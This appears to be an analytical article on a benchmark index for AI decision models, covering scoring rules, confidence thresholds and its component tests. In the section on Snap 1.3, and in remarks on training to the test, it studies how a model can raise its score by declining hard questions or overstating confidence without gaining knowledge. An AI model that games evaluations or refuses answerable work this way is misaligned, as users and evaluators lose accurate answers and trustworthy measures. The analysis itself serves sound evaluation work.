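The base model scores below 50, so an average user would have done better by routing every question. The ordinary reward made the model much more accurate, but the model's Decision Score equals its accuracy, as it would if the model always reported complete confidence. With the combined reward, accuracy was about one percentage point lower and the Decision Score was almost eight points higher. On six other datasets, the ordinary reward lowered the model's average Decision Score from 56 to 54, while the combined reward raised it to 68.

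Some decision models learn from closely related rewards. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open reimplementation of Jev's unpublished training method. The reimplementation picks an option at random according to the model's probabilities, then gives a reward of c − p. An option with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.1 if it is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong, as with the support desk above. On average, this reward moves the model toward a lower Brier score. In *SanSi*, a reward of the same kind gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training on labelled answers, and in all three runs it gave a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy.

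Training a model this way optimizes it for something close to what the index measures. A proper score can improve only through better answers or better probabilities, so this is not gaming in the usual sense.

A developer can get a probability from an ordinary language model by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, while a decision model gives a probability in one attempt. Roitman calculates that, in the worst case, repeated asking takes about 97 attempts to estimate the probability to within 0.1 and about 9,600 to estimate it to within 0.01.

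*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, points out that the combined reward has a drawback for training, because the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. Both are 50 on the index's scale. The paper proposes a reward that always keeps right answers above wrong ones. The overlap matters less for ranking. The preferred answer to a yes/no question has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a right answer gets at least 87.5 and a wrong one at most 37.5. Confidence can come close to 0 on AA-Paperclip, where it is a product of 15 numbers. It can also fall when a model puts probability on "I don't know", which Artificial Analysis does not count towards p.

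### Probabilities that the score ignores

The Decision Score uses only the highest of a model's probabilities. Suppose two models both send the payout ticket to the technical team with a confidence of 0.5, when it belongs with billing. Both score 37.5, even if the first gave billing a probability of 0.45 and the second gave it 0.05. The first model is more useful to a clerk who sees the two most likely teams, and to a program that combines the probabilities with other evidence. A Brier score calculated over all the options would be better for the first model.

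The formula also gives no partial credit on ordered scales. If a customer is angry, "frustrated" is a smaller mistake than "calm", but both answers get the same score when given with the same confidence.

Using only the chosen option does have advantages. It matches the decision to act or route, and it works the same way for two options or 255. For yes/no questions, it loses no information about the probabilities, because the second is always 1 minus the first.

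### A user who acts only above 95%

The equal weight given to every threshold is harder to defend. If a company lets software act only when confidence is above 0.95, because mistakes are expensive, most of the score depends on thresholds the company would never use. Thresholds above 0.95 contribute at most 0.125 of the 100 points for a right answer, though they can subtract almost 5 points for a wrong one.

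Two invented models show how much this can matter. The first reports 0.8 for every answer and is right 80% of the time. The second reports 0.99 on half its answers and is right on 99% of them, and reports 0.55 on the rest and is right on 55%. Both are calibrated and both score 82. The first is more accurate, at 80% compared with 77%, but the company would have to route all its answers. The second would handle half the company's work, with one mistake per hundred answers.

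Flores and colleagues found a real case in which the choice of thresholds reverses a ranking. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is above a certain level, but guidelines differ on whether that level should be 1.66%, 3% or something in between. The researchers compared four models for predicting the risk, including one tuned around a threshold of 2%. That model had by far the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the other three, but it ranked best when the researchers averaged only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

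Their method needs little extra calculation. It moves any prediction outside the chosen range to the nearest end of the range, then compares squared errors. Artificial Analysis already collects the confidences, so it could use a version of this method to publish a second score for cautious users, covering thresholds from 0.9 to 1.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that, as the statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989, every proper score is a weighted mixture of the losses from mistakes at different thresholds. No choice of weights is neutral. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares the weights for the two best-known scores. The Brier score weighs all thresholds equally, while log loss weighs threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 21 at 0.95 and about 101 at 0.99. Log loss therefore separates degrees of overconfidence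 that barely change the Decision Score. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence gets 1 point and one given with 0.999 gets 0.1, while the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

Evaluators can also design weights for a particular purpose. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that estimate their chance of finishing a task, where false optimism can delay a handover to a person. Such choices can change which forecaster ranks first. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that different proper scores often rank the same forecasters differently, and says there is no obvious reason to prefer one in general.

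Equal weights are still a reasonable default for a public ranking, whose readers differ in how much each kind of mistake matters to them. They also improve on common practice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that fewer than 15% evaluated yes/no classifiers with proper scores. At two of the conferences, more than half used accuracy, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

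The Decision Score assumes that users take confidence at face value and set a threshold that matches their costs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested two models on the same data and found that the better one depended on how users set the threshold. The first model was better at ranking cases from least to most likely, but its probabilities were poor. Users who took the probabilities at face value had an average loss of 0.33 with the first model and 0.23 with the second. When users instead chose the threshold by rank, so that a set share of cases fell above it, the losses were 0.19 and 0.25. A company that tunes its threshold on its own labelled examples may therefore prefer a model with a lower Decision Score.

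Accuracy is the better guide for users who never adjust the threshold, including those whom Husain and Saha saw keeping the default of 0.50. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proved that when the threshold is fixed and all cost ratios are equally likely, a yes/no model's average loss equals its error rate.

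## How does the index test document work, workplace judgement and tool use?

More than half of the index, 55%, comes from three tests of practical work: AA-Paperclip, EvalSafe-O*NET-AA and When2Call.

### An invoice with 15 questions

AA-Paperclip has 1,500 documents of three kinds: résumés, receipts and invoices, and research papers on AI and machine learning. For each document, a model makes five decisions and extracts ten facts. The documents are private, so the example here is invented.

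A sign maker sends a dental practice an invoice for two window signs at £340 each, plus £150 for fitting them. That comes to £830, and tax at 20% brings the total to £996. The invoice has an issue date of 3 November and a due date of 3 December. A line at the bottom reads "Second sign to follow in January". The ten facts could be the supplier, the customer, the invoice number, the purchase order number, the two dates, the fitting charge, the subtotal, the tax and the total. The five decisions could be these:

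| Decision | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of document is this? | invoice, receipt, quote, statement | invoice |
| Which budget should pay for it? | premises, clinical supplies, staff, travel | premises |
| Does it charge for anything not yet delivered? | yes, no | yes |
| Does it need a manager's approval, if the limit is £1,000 including tax? | yes, no | no |
| When is payment due, if today is 1 December? | overdue, this week, later | this week |

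Decision models in the index choose from a fixed set of options, so an extraction question presumably lists candidate values. For the total, these might be £996, £830, £680 and £166. All four amounts could appear on the invoice, and the model has to identify which one is the total. The decisions take more work because the model has to relate separate pieces of information. It has to connect a charge near the top with a note at the bottom to detect the undelivered sign, and compare the total with a limit that isn't on the invoice to settle the approval question.

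The launch results show a similar difference. Artificial Analysis reports that Drex Max v1.1 made all five decisions correctly on 71% of documents and all ten extractions correctly on 88%, even though each document has twice as many extractions. If mistakes are independent, the model gets about one decision in 15 wrong, but only about one extraction in 80. Drex Max would pass 71% of documents if its extractions were perfect and nothing else changed, compared with 88% if its decisions were perfect instead.

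### How 97% of answers becomes 63% of documents

A document passes only if all 15 answers are right, so Drex Max passes only 63% of documents even though it gets 97% of answers right. Independent mistakes would produce the same pass rate, since 0.97 to the 15th power is 0.63. Multiplying its results for decisions (0.71) and extractions (0.88) gives 0.62.

The last column below reverses the calculation, using the share of documents each model passes to estimate the share of individual answers it gets right.

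| Model | Type | Documents passed | Answers right, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | language model | 92% | 99.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | language model | 86% | 99.0% |
| Snap 1.3 | decision model | 69% | 97.6% |
| Drex Max v1.1 | decision model | 63% | 97.0% |
| GLiDE v1.2 | decision model | 62% | 96.9% |
| Decider v1.2 | decision model | 55% | 96.1% |
| Clef | decision model | 36% | 93.4% |
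| Celeris-1.1 Decision | decision model | 24% | 90.9% |

Snap 1.3's result dates from December, and the others date from the launch in November. Haiku's estimated accuracy on single answers is less than nine percentage points higher than Celeris's, but its share of documents passed is 68 points higher.

Haiku's published accuracy on single answers is 99%. At exactly 99%, the calculation gives a pass rate of 86% of documents, but Haiku passed 92%. Rounding could explain the difference, because 99.4% also rounds to 99%. Otherwise, Haiku's mistakes must cluster in a few documents.

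Under this rule, a document with 14 of 15 answers right scores the same as one with none right. Drex Max's 3% error rate means about 675 wrong answers out of 22,500, in about 555 failed documents, so most of the documents it fails contain a single mistake. How much that mistake matters depends on the job. Payment software that reads the wrong total pays the wrong amount, but a recruiter who searches thousands of résumés by skill loses little if one graduation year is wrong.

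A company can also handle each answer about a document separately. A decision model gives a probability for every answer, so software could accept 14 answers about the invoice and ask a clerk only about the budget. The pass rate doesn't measure how well a model would work this way, and it probably makes decision models look less useful for it than they are.

A strictly marked test can still be easy for the best language models. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, its version of a test by the data company Surge AI, also has an all-pass score. It uses long professional documents and detailed criteria for answers, and the best model, Gemini 4 Neon (High), scores 33.4%. AA-Paperclip's receipts and résumés are evidently easier, since Haiku fails only 8% of documents. AA-Paperclip still has plenty of room to separate decision models, but little to separate the strongest language models.

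### Confidence in a whole document

A model's confidence in a document is the product of its 15 answer probabilities, so one doubtful answer can lower it substantially. If a model gives 0.98 to fourteen of its answers about the invoice and 0.60 to the one about the budget, its confidence in the document is 0.45. To clear a threshold of 0.9, it would need to give each answer a probability of about 0.993.

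The product is too low when one mistake makes another more likely. On the invoice, for example, a model that misreads the total as £1,096 will probably get the approval question wrong too.

Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly on clear receipts and 79% on faded ones, and one receipt in ten is faded. It can't distinguish the two kinds, so it reports a probability of 0.97 for every answer. This is perfectly calibrated for single answers, since 97% are correct overall. Multiplying the probabilities for all the answers on a receipt gives 0.63, but the model passes 78% of the receipts. The mismatch lowers its Decision Score by only about one point. It would affect a user with a threshold of 0.7 much more, because their software would send every receipt to a person. A model that recognised faded print and reported 0.79 for answers on those receipts and 0.99 for the others would not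 have this problem.

Drex Max's decision and extraction mistakes show little sign of clustering in the same documents. It gets a decision wrong on 29% of documents and an extraction wrong on 12%. It makes at least one of these mistakes on 37%, so it must make both on about 4%, close to the 3.5% expected if the mistakes were independent. The announcement doesn't give this breakdown for other models, which may behave differently.

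More accurate confidence estimates can also raise a model's score on this test. Artificial Analysis reports that Snap's pass rate rose from 62% to 69% between versions 1.2 and 1.3, and its Decision Score on AA-Paperclip rose by 6 points. The increase of seven percentage points in accuracy accounts for 3.5 of those points, so the other 2.5 must have come from a drop of about 0.05 in its Brier score.

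### Judgements from the workplace

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes each job's tasks and required skills. According to its entry in an online catalogue of economic datasets, O*NET has drawn on information from about 225,000 workers and 10,000 experts since 2001.

AI researchers like the O*NET database because it offers a ready-made list of what people do at work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks to O*NET's 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. The benchmarks cover only 924 of the tasks, about 5%. They reach 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

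O*NET describes work but does not include the documents workers handle, so anyone who builds a test from it has to find or write those documents, choose the questions and decide the right answers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI did this for 44 occupations in *GDPval*, using the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to build the tasks.

EvalSafe-O*NET-AA is based on TypeSafe's O*NET benchmark. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard describes its content as "judgements about workplace documents". In an invented example, a hotel's night log records that a guest smelled gas near the kitchen, and that the porter opened a window and wrote "OK now". A model might have to judge whether the day manager should act before breakfast, and rate the incident's seriousness on a four-level scale.

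Anyone can check an invoice total against the page, but two experienced hotel managers might disagree about how serious a gas smell is. The value of a test of workplace judgement therefore depends on who supplied the reference answers. In its announcement and on the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis does not explain how TypeSafe produced these answers or list what it changed in its own implementation.

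TypeSafe's launch tests measured agreement with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, according to paddo. It is unclear whether the O*NET benchmark uses the same method. If it does, other models from the same companies may have an advantage. GPT-6 Luna comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Haiku 5.5 from the same company as Fable 5.1. Luna and Haiku 5.5 had the highest index scores that Artificial Analysis reported at the launch of version 2.

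Averaged references would also make marking awkward. Suppose one reference model gives a 0.9 probability that the manager should act and the other gives 0.4. The average is 0.65, but the Decision Score counts each answer as right or wrong, so 0.65 would have to become "yes". A model that answered "no" with a confidence of 0.55 would be marked wrong even though the reference models disagreed.

Until it is clear where the reference answers came from, EvalSafe-O*NET-AA is weaker evidence of quality than AA-Paperclip, where people can check at least the extracted facts against the page. Because of EvalSafe-O*NET-AA's weight in the index, reference answers that unfairly gave a model 10 extra points would raise its index score by only 1.5, but that is still more than the gap between the three leading decision models at launch.

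### When to call a tool

Language models often use tools, which are programs that perform tasks such as fetching a share price or searching a customer database. A developer describes the tools in the model's instructions. To use one, the model writes a short piece of code with the tool's name and the inputs it needs, such as a city and a date. Other software runs the tool and returns the result.

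Most earlier tests checked whether a model wrote this code correctly. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, tests whether a model correctly decides when to write it. Researchers have since used the test to study how models make choices, including two small reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026).

Suppose a model has one tool, which gives the forecast for a city on a given date. These invented questions have different right responses:

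| User's question | Right response |
|---|---|
| What will the weather be in Lisbon on Friday? | Call the forecast tool |
| What will the weather be on Friday? | Ask which city |
| How high will the tide be in Lisbon on Friday? | Say that it can't answer |

The model can also answer directly, with something like "Sunny, 24 degrees". Ross and colleagues kept only questions that require a tool, such as a source of live information, a database or specialised software, so a direct answer is always wrong because the model has made it up.

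The test has 3,652 questions. In 1,295 of them the right response is a tool call, in 1,062 it is a follow-up question, and in the other 1,295 it is an admission that the model can't answer. Two or more tools come with 2,682 of the questions, so the model has to check whether any of them fits. No tools come with 258 questions, so a model that chooses a tool call there has invented a tool.

A decision model can't write the code for a tool call, but it can make this choice before a language model writes it. A company might use a decision model to stop an assistant from booking a table before the customer has given a date.

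### How the questions became multiple choice

Ross and colleagues started with questions that people had written for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established test of tool use. They used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to remove the questions that a well-informed model could answer without a tool. They then had Mixtral make up to three questions from each one that remained:

- The original question, which the tool can answer.
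- The same question without one piece of information that the tool requires.
- A new question on a related subject, which the tool can't answer.

When2Call has fewer questions with missing information because it leaves out that version when a tool requires fewer than two inputs. Removing the only input would leave an empty question such as "What is the current stock price?". The tool in the last version covers a related subject, which makes the test harder. In the Berkeley test, a tool that doesn't fit the question is often about something else entirely, so a model can easily reject it. In When2Call, the tool might retrieve student records while the user asks for grades.

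For every question, the researchers prepared all four responses in full, including the code for the tool call. They calculated the probability each model gave each response, adjusted it for length, and took the highest-scoring response as the model's choice. They did not ask models to pick a letter from (a) to (d) because the order of the options can affect the result. Companies often don't give outsiders the response probabilities. For those companies' models, the researchers used 300 of the questions, let the model reply freely, and had GPT-4 Turbo sort the replies into the four types.

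A decision model needs neither method because it returns a probability for every option on a list. However, because the model reads the options as a list, their order may influence its answer, a problem that Ross and colleagues' method avoided. The index measures this effect separately, in AA-Symmetry.

### What the test catches and what it misses

The models in the 2025 paper are long out of date, but their mistakes show why the test has all three kinds of question. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B called a tool on nearly every question where that was right. It also called one on 1,009 of the 1,062 questions where it should have asked for information, and on 1,030 of the 1,295 where it should have said that it couldn't answer. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only questions the tools could answer. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B asked for information much more often, but it correctly said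 that it couldn't answer on only 56 questions. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the existing models the researchers tested, and was right 64% of the time.

Training can correct these habits, but it can also make a model too cautious. Ross and colleagues published a matching set of training questions and used it to train an NVIDIA model with eight billion parameters. The model's correct admissions of inability rose from 218 to 850, and its correct follow-up questions from 288 to 681. Its correct tool calls fell from 1,261 to 992 because it had become too cautious, but its overall accuracy still rose from 49% to 70%. Any maker of a decision model could use the same public training set, which would teach the model a real skill but also patterns specific to this test.

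One such habit is never answering directly, which lets a model rule out one of the four options before it reads the question. A guesser with calibrated confidence would then average 55.6 on the Decision Score instead of 53.1.

Ross and colleagues also found faults in nine of the 50 questions they inspected that the tools should not be able to answer. Some were vague, some referred to things they had not mentioned, and three were partly answerable without a tool. In one question from the Berkeley test, the user wants a forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park. A reply that the trees will grow a moderate amount is unhelpful, but not exactly false. The researchers also inspected 50 questions with missing information and found no faults. These flaws matter most when models score highly, because a small gap between two good models may then be due to flawed questions.

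When2Call also excludes arithmetic and other questions that a model might answer either alone or with a tool. Ross and colleagues removed them because the better option depends on how the user weighs accuracy against time and computing cost. A model could therefore do well on the test and still waste money by calling a calculator to add two small numbers.

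## What happens when a model says it does not know?

In When2Call, the right response to about a third of the questions is to admit being unable to answer, and a model that does so on those questions gets full marks. In AA-Omniscience-Decision and HLE-MultiChoice, the questions have a right answer on the list, and "I don't know" is an extra option that never counts as right. A model that puts all its probability on that option still gets 50 points out of 100. Each of these two tests makes up 15% of the index, so a model that declined every question in both would get 15 of the index's 100 points from them.

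### Facts that only an expert would know

AA-Omniscience-Decision is a private multiple-choice adaptation of AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis built to measure how often language models make up facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough, and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones.

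One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. In the original test, a language model must give the answer, 24.8, without looking anything up. Its instructions state that saying it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model marks the reply as correct, partially correct (for example, "25"), incorrect or not attempted.

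A decision model can't write "24.8", so it needs a list of options, such as 21.3, 24.8, 28.0, 31.6 and "I don't know". The list makes the question easier, because a model may recognise a figure it could not have recalled, and a blind guess among the four figures is right one time in four. It also makes marking simpler, because no option is partially correct.

Two different tests are numbered v1.1. AA-Omniscience-Decision v1.1 is the version with the varied "I don't know" option. AA-Omniscience v1.1 is a separate revision of the original test. For that revision, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, and added new ones for a total of 3,000.

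### Exam questions chosen because models failed them

HLE-MultiChoice comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each, and that about 14% include an image. The index uses only the multiple-choice questions without images. Artificial Analysis counts 2,158 text-only questions in the exam, so HLE-MultiChoice has roughly 500 questions if the same share of those are multiple choice.

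In one example, the experts define a random process that moves along the edges of a network and ask for which class of networks it settles into a uniform distribution. The five options include "all connected graphs" and "all connected bipartite graphs". A model that reasons at length has some chance of working this out. Decision models answer in a single step, so they must rely on what they learned in training.

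The selection process makes the questions harder still. Contributors submitted each question to several leading language models, and a multiple-choice question went forward only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Models usually do worse than chance when a wrong option looks right, so the exam contains many questions with a convincing wrong answer, at least for models similar to those of early 2025.

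Those models fell into them with great confidence. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the whole exam right, and the typical gap between its stated confidence and accuracy was 89 percentage points, so it must have been around 90% confident. That combination gets a Decision Score of roughly 10, while declining every question gets 50. Language models have improved a great deal since then. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the text-only questions. Decision models have not kept up, as Snap's results below show.

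### Ten wordings of the same option

Both tests now use the same ten phrasings, which might include "I'm not sure", "I can't tell" or "None that I can confirm" (these examples are invented). Using several phrasings makes it harder to train a model on one phrase, and it also tests something users need.

A support desk that wants uncertain tickets set aside will write its own option, perhaps "unclear, send to supervisor", which a model that recognises only "I don't know" would ignore. Ten phrasings are still few, though, and a determined model maker could train on a few hundred.

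The "I don't know" option also lets a model lower its confidence in every answer to zero. Without it, the most likely of five answers must have a probability of at least 0.2. A model can also use the option to hedge, for example by giving 0.4 to one answer, 0.3 to "I don't know" and 0.3 to the rest. Its confidence is then 0.4. If it had to share the 0.3 on "I don't know" among the answers in proportion to their probabilities, its confidence would be 0.57. Hedging lowers its score from 91 to 82 if the answer is right, and raises it from 34 to 42 if the answer is wrong.

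### The non-hallucination rate

Besides the Decision Score, the leaderboard lists two figures for each of these tests. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, so declining lowers it just as a wrong answer does. The non-hallucination rate looks only at the questions the model didn't get right, and measures how many of them it declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct, and the non-hallucination rate is 1 minus that. In a multiple-choice test without partial answers, this gives

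non-hallucination rate = declined / (declined + wrong)

A model that gets 30 questions right, 40 wrong and declines 30 therefore has a rate of 30/70, or 43%.

The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that declines every question gets a perfect 100%. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, LFM3-1.7B, a very small language model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) has the highest accuracy, 79%, but does far worse on this measure. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% of questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%.

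The non-hallucination rate is useful only alongside accuracy, because it can fall when a model learns more. If a model gets 20 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 60, its rate is 75%. If it then learns the answers to 40 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 50%.

### What declining earns

If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports a confidence of p, its average Decision Score is

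50 + 50p(2q − p)

Declining with full confidence sets p to 0, which gives a score of 50. Routing everything also scores 50, and the two should match because a declined question goes to someone else at every threshold.

Declining therefore scores higher than answering only when the model's confidence, p, is more than twice its real chance of being right, q. A model that reports its true chance scores 50 + 50q², which is never below 50.

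| Chance of being right | Declines | Reports the true chance | Reports 0.5 | Reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 50.5 | 42.5 | 18.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 52 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| 30% | 50 | 54.5 | 52.5 | 36.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 54.5 |

If an answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, giving it scores at least as well as declining, however overconfident the model is, because p can't exceed 1. Ordinary overconfidence is also too mild to make declining worthwhile. In Islam's test of Jev, the overconfident answers were right 44% of the time at a confidence of about 0.65, and even these would average 57.5. In such cases, recalibrating the model is better than having it decline. Islam used 50 labelled messages to fit a single correction that spreads out or sharpens a model's probabilities, and it cut Jev's calibration error by a third.

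The original AA-Omniscience scoring is a special case of this formula. Jackson and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, then average the points and multiply by 100. If a decision model always either declined or answered with a confidence of 1, its Decision Score would be 50 plus half that score. Both scores penalize wrong answers for the same reason. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that marking schemes without a penalty for errors encourage models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question.

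The two scores treat low-confidence answers differently. An answer with a 30% chance of being right loses 40 points of net score on average, so a language model should not give it. Under the Decision Score, the same answer gains 4.5 points if the model reports a confidence of 0.3. A model with calibrated probabilities therefore gives less information by saying "I don't know" than by answering with low confidence.

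Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested, but note that none did this. The lowest share of questions attempted by any model was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. They also suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version, which would make a guess worthwhile at a one-in-three chance of being right instead of one in two.

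### Snap 1.3 answers less and scores more

A year later, Subquadratic's decision model Snap went well below 42%. Artificial Analysis reports that Snap 1.3 attempted 22% of the questions in HLE-MultiChoice, down from 50% for Snap 1.2, and that its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%. Its Decision Score on the test nevertheless rose, and Artificial Analysis attributes the gain to abstention. Per 1,000 questions, the figures work out as follows:

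| | Snap 1.2 | Snap 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong | 410 | 200 |
| Declined | 500 | 780 |
| Share of attempts that were right | 18% | 9% |
| Non-hallucination rate | 55% | 80% |

The charitable interpretation is that the model has learned its limits. Snap 1.2 was right on 18% of the questions it attempted, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. For a model this inaccurate, saying it does not know more often is an improvement, because it now gives about half as many wrong answers.

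How much this should raise its score depends on how confident it was. If both versions reported 0.9 confidence on every answer they attempted, Snap 1.2 would score about 38 and Snap 1.3 about 43. At 0.5 they would tie at 48, and at 0.3 Snap 1.2 would be slightly ahead. So either Snap 1.2 was usually more than 50% confident in answers that were right 18% of the time, or Snap 1.3 also became less confident in the answers it still gives. Either would mean that calibration improved.

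The other interpretation is that the score rewards models for not answering hard questions, whether or not they can tell which ones they would get right. A model that could tell would drop its worst guesses first, so a larger share of its attempts would be right. That share halved from Snap 1.2 to Snap 1.3. If Snap 1.3 attempts only questions that Snap 1.2 also attempted, and gives the same answers, then 70 of the 280 answers it dropped were right (25%), compared with 9% of those it kept.

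Part of this may be because the exam's questions were kept for being ones that models got wrong, so those a cautious model still answers may be the most misleading. The test also has around 500 questions, so 2% is only about ten right answers. AA-Omniscience-Decision would be a fairer test of self-knowledge, since its questions are hard but nobody selected them because models did no better than random guessing.

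Even so, the figures fit a model that has learned to avoid a type of question better than they fit one that has learned to spot its own mistakes. A maker could train a model to decline anything that resembles a graduate exam without giving it new knowledge or teaching it to judge individual questions. Declining these questions is also close to the best a weak model can do on this test. A program that chose "I don't know" every time would score 50. If Snap 1.3 puts nearly all its probability on "I don't know" when it declines, it can score at most 51, even if its confidence perfectly separated its few right answers from the wrong ones.

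The scoring gives makers little reason to aim for more than a model that declines every question. If a calibrated model got 18% of all the questions right but couldn't tell which ones, it would score 51.6, which is 1.6 points more than if it had declined them all. That would add a quarter of a point to its index score, and eliminating overconfidence would add far more. For decision models at this level, HLE-MultiChoice mostly tests whether they avoid overconfidence, although the leaderboard lists it under reasoning.

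The change had little effect on Snap's ranking. Most of its four-point rise on the index came from other tests, and abstaining on this exam probably added about half a point. An accuracy of 2% is good evidence that Snap 1.3 has not memorised the exam's published answers.

### What a user gains and loses

A user who switches from Snap 1.2 to Snap 1.3 for questions like these avoids 210 wrong answers per thousand, loses 70 right ones, and has to route 280 more questions. If routing a question costs $1 and always produces the right answer, and acting on a wrong answer costs $2, Snap 1.2 would cost the user $1,320 per thousand questions and Snap 1.3 would cost $1,180. The switch would save $140, but routing every question would cost only $1,000.

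For a user who acts on every answer the model doesn't decline to give, Snap 1.3 is never cheaper than both Snap 1.2 and routing everything. It beats Snap 1.2 only if a wrong answer costs at least 33% more than routing, and it beats routing everything only if a wrong answer costs less than 10% more. The user could do better by also setting a confidence threshold, if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

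Declining is more useful on easier work. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 support tickets and is 95% accurate on 900 of them, but would get only 40 of the other 100 right. If it declines those 100, the user avoids 60 mistakes but pays to route all 100, including the 40 the model would have sorted correctly. This is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about 1.7 times as much as routing a ticket. If mistakes cost less than that, the user would prefer the model to guess.

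If a model answers "I don't know", the software sends the question elsewhere, whatever its confidence threshold. If the model instead gives an answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.4, the threshold determines whether the software accepts it. Users write the list of options, so they can leave out "I don't know" and force the model to give an answer and a confidence that the software can compare with its threshold. This also means that a model's tendency to decline helps only users who remember to add the option.

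The value of declining also depends on where the question goes next. At the average costs per task that Artificial Analysis measured across the index, sending the extra 280 questions to GPT-6 Luna (Max) would cost about 43 cents, and sending them to Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) about $1.75. That is less than a cent for each wrong answer avoided if the stronger model answers correctly, which it often won't on exam questions this hard. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model than either, missed 44.5% of the text-only questions, so a user who needs the right answer would have to send many of them to a human expert.

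## Does a model answer the same when the question is reworded?

AA-Symmetry measures whether a model keeps its answer, and its confidence in that answer, when Artificial Analysis asks the same question in a different form. It is the only test in the index that doesn't score whether answers are correct. It launched with 120 base questions and 440 variations. Some variations reorder the options, others swap their labels, and others negate a yes/no question.

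### One question in three forms

Suppose a model reads the ticket about the failed payouts and answers one question in three forms:

| Form | Question | Options | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Does this ticket need a reply today? | yes, no | yes, 0.80 |
| Options reordered | Does this ticket need a reply today? | no, yes | yes, 0.76 |
| Question negated | Can this ticket go without a reply today? | yes, no | no, 0.70 |

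The confidence changes with the wording, but the decision is the same each time, because "no" to the negated question also means that the customer needs a reply today.

Artificial Analysis scores a question 0 if the most probable option changes between its forms. Otherwise the Symmetry Score is

1 − range of (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where p is the probability of that option, K is the number of options, and the range is the highest value minus the lowest. For the three answers above, K is 2, so the fraction is 0.60, 0.52 and 0.40. The range is 0.20 and the score is 0.80. If the question had four options and the confidences were the same, the range would be 0.13 and the score 0.87. The same movement costs more on a yes/no question because the confidence has less room to move, from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0.25 to 1. Averaging over all the questions and multiplying by 100 gives the test's score.

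The formula doesn't take the correct answer into account, so a model that sends the payout ticket to sales with a confidence of 0.9, whatever the order of the teams, gets full marks. A model can also raise its score by overstating its confidence. If the model in the table reported 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, its score would rise from 0.80 to 0.94, although its answers would be no more reliable. The other five tests discourage this because the Decision Score penalizes overconfidence.

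The score penalizes close calls heavily. If a model answers "yes" at 0.51 and, after the options are reordered, "no" at 0.51, its probability for "yes" has moved by only 0.02, but it scores 0. A model that stays with "yes" but moves from 0.55 to 0.95 scores 0.2. A support desk with a threshold of 0.9 would be better off with the first model, because its software would send the ticket to a person both times. With the second model, whether a person checked the answer would depend on the order of the options.

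### Why Mammoth scored 96

Mammoth 27B had a Symmetry Score of 96 at the launch of version 2. Artificial Analysis reports that it kept the same answer across all forms of 99% of the questions, which is all but one of the 120. Drex Max v1.1 did so on 91% of questions, GLiDE v1.2 on 88% and Clef on 67%. Each percentage is also the highest Symmetry Score the model could get, because a question with a changed answer scores 0. Mammoth scored only three points below its maximum, so its confidence also changed little, typically by about two percentage points.

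Much of Mammoth's consistency came from declining to answer. The same was true of Elephant 9B, a smaller model in the same family, which scored 93. AA-Symmetry gives 100 points for consistently declining, while the knowledge tests give only 50 for a confident "I don't know".

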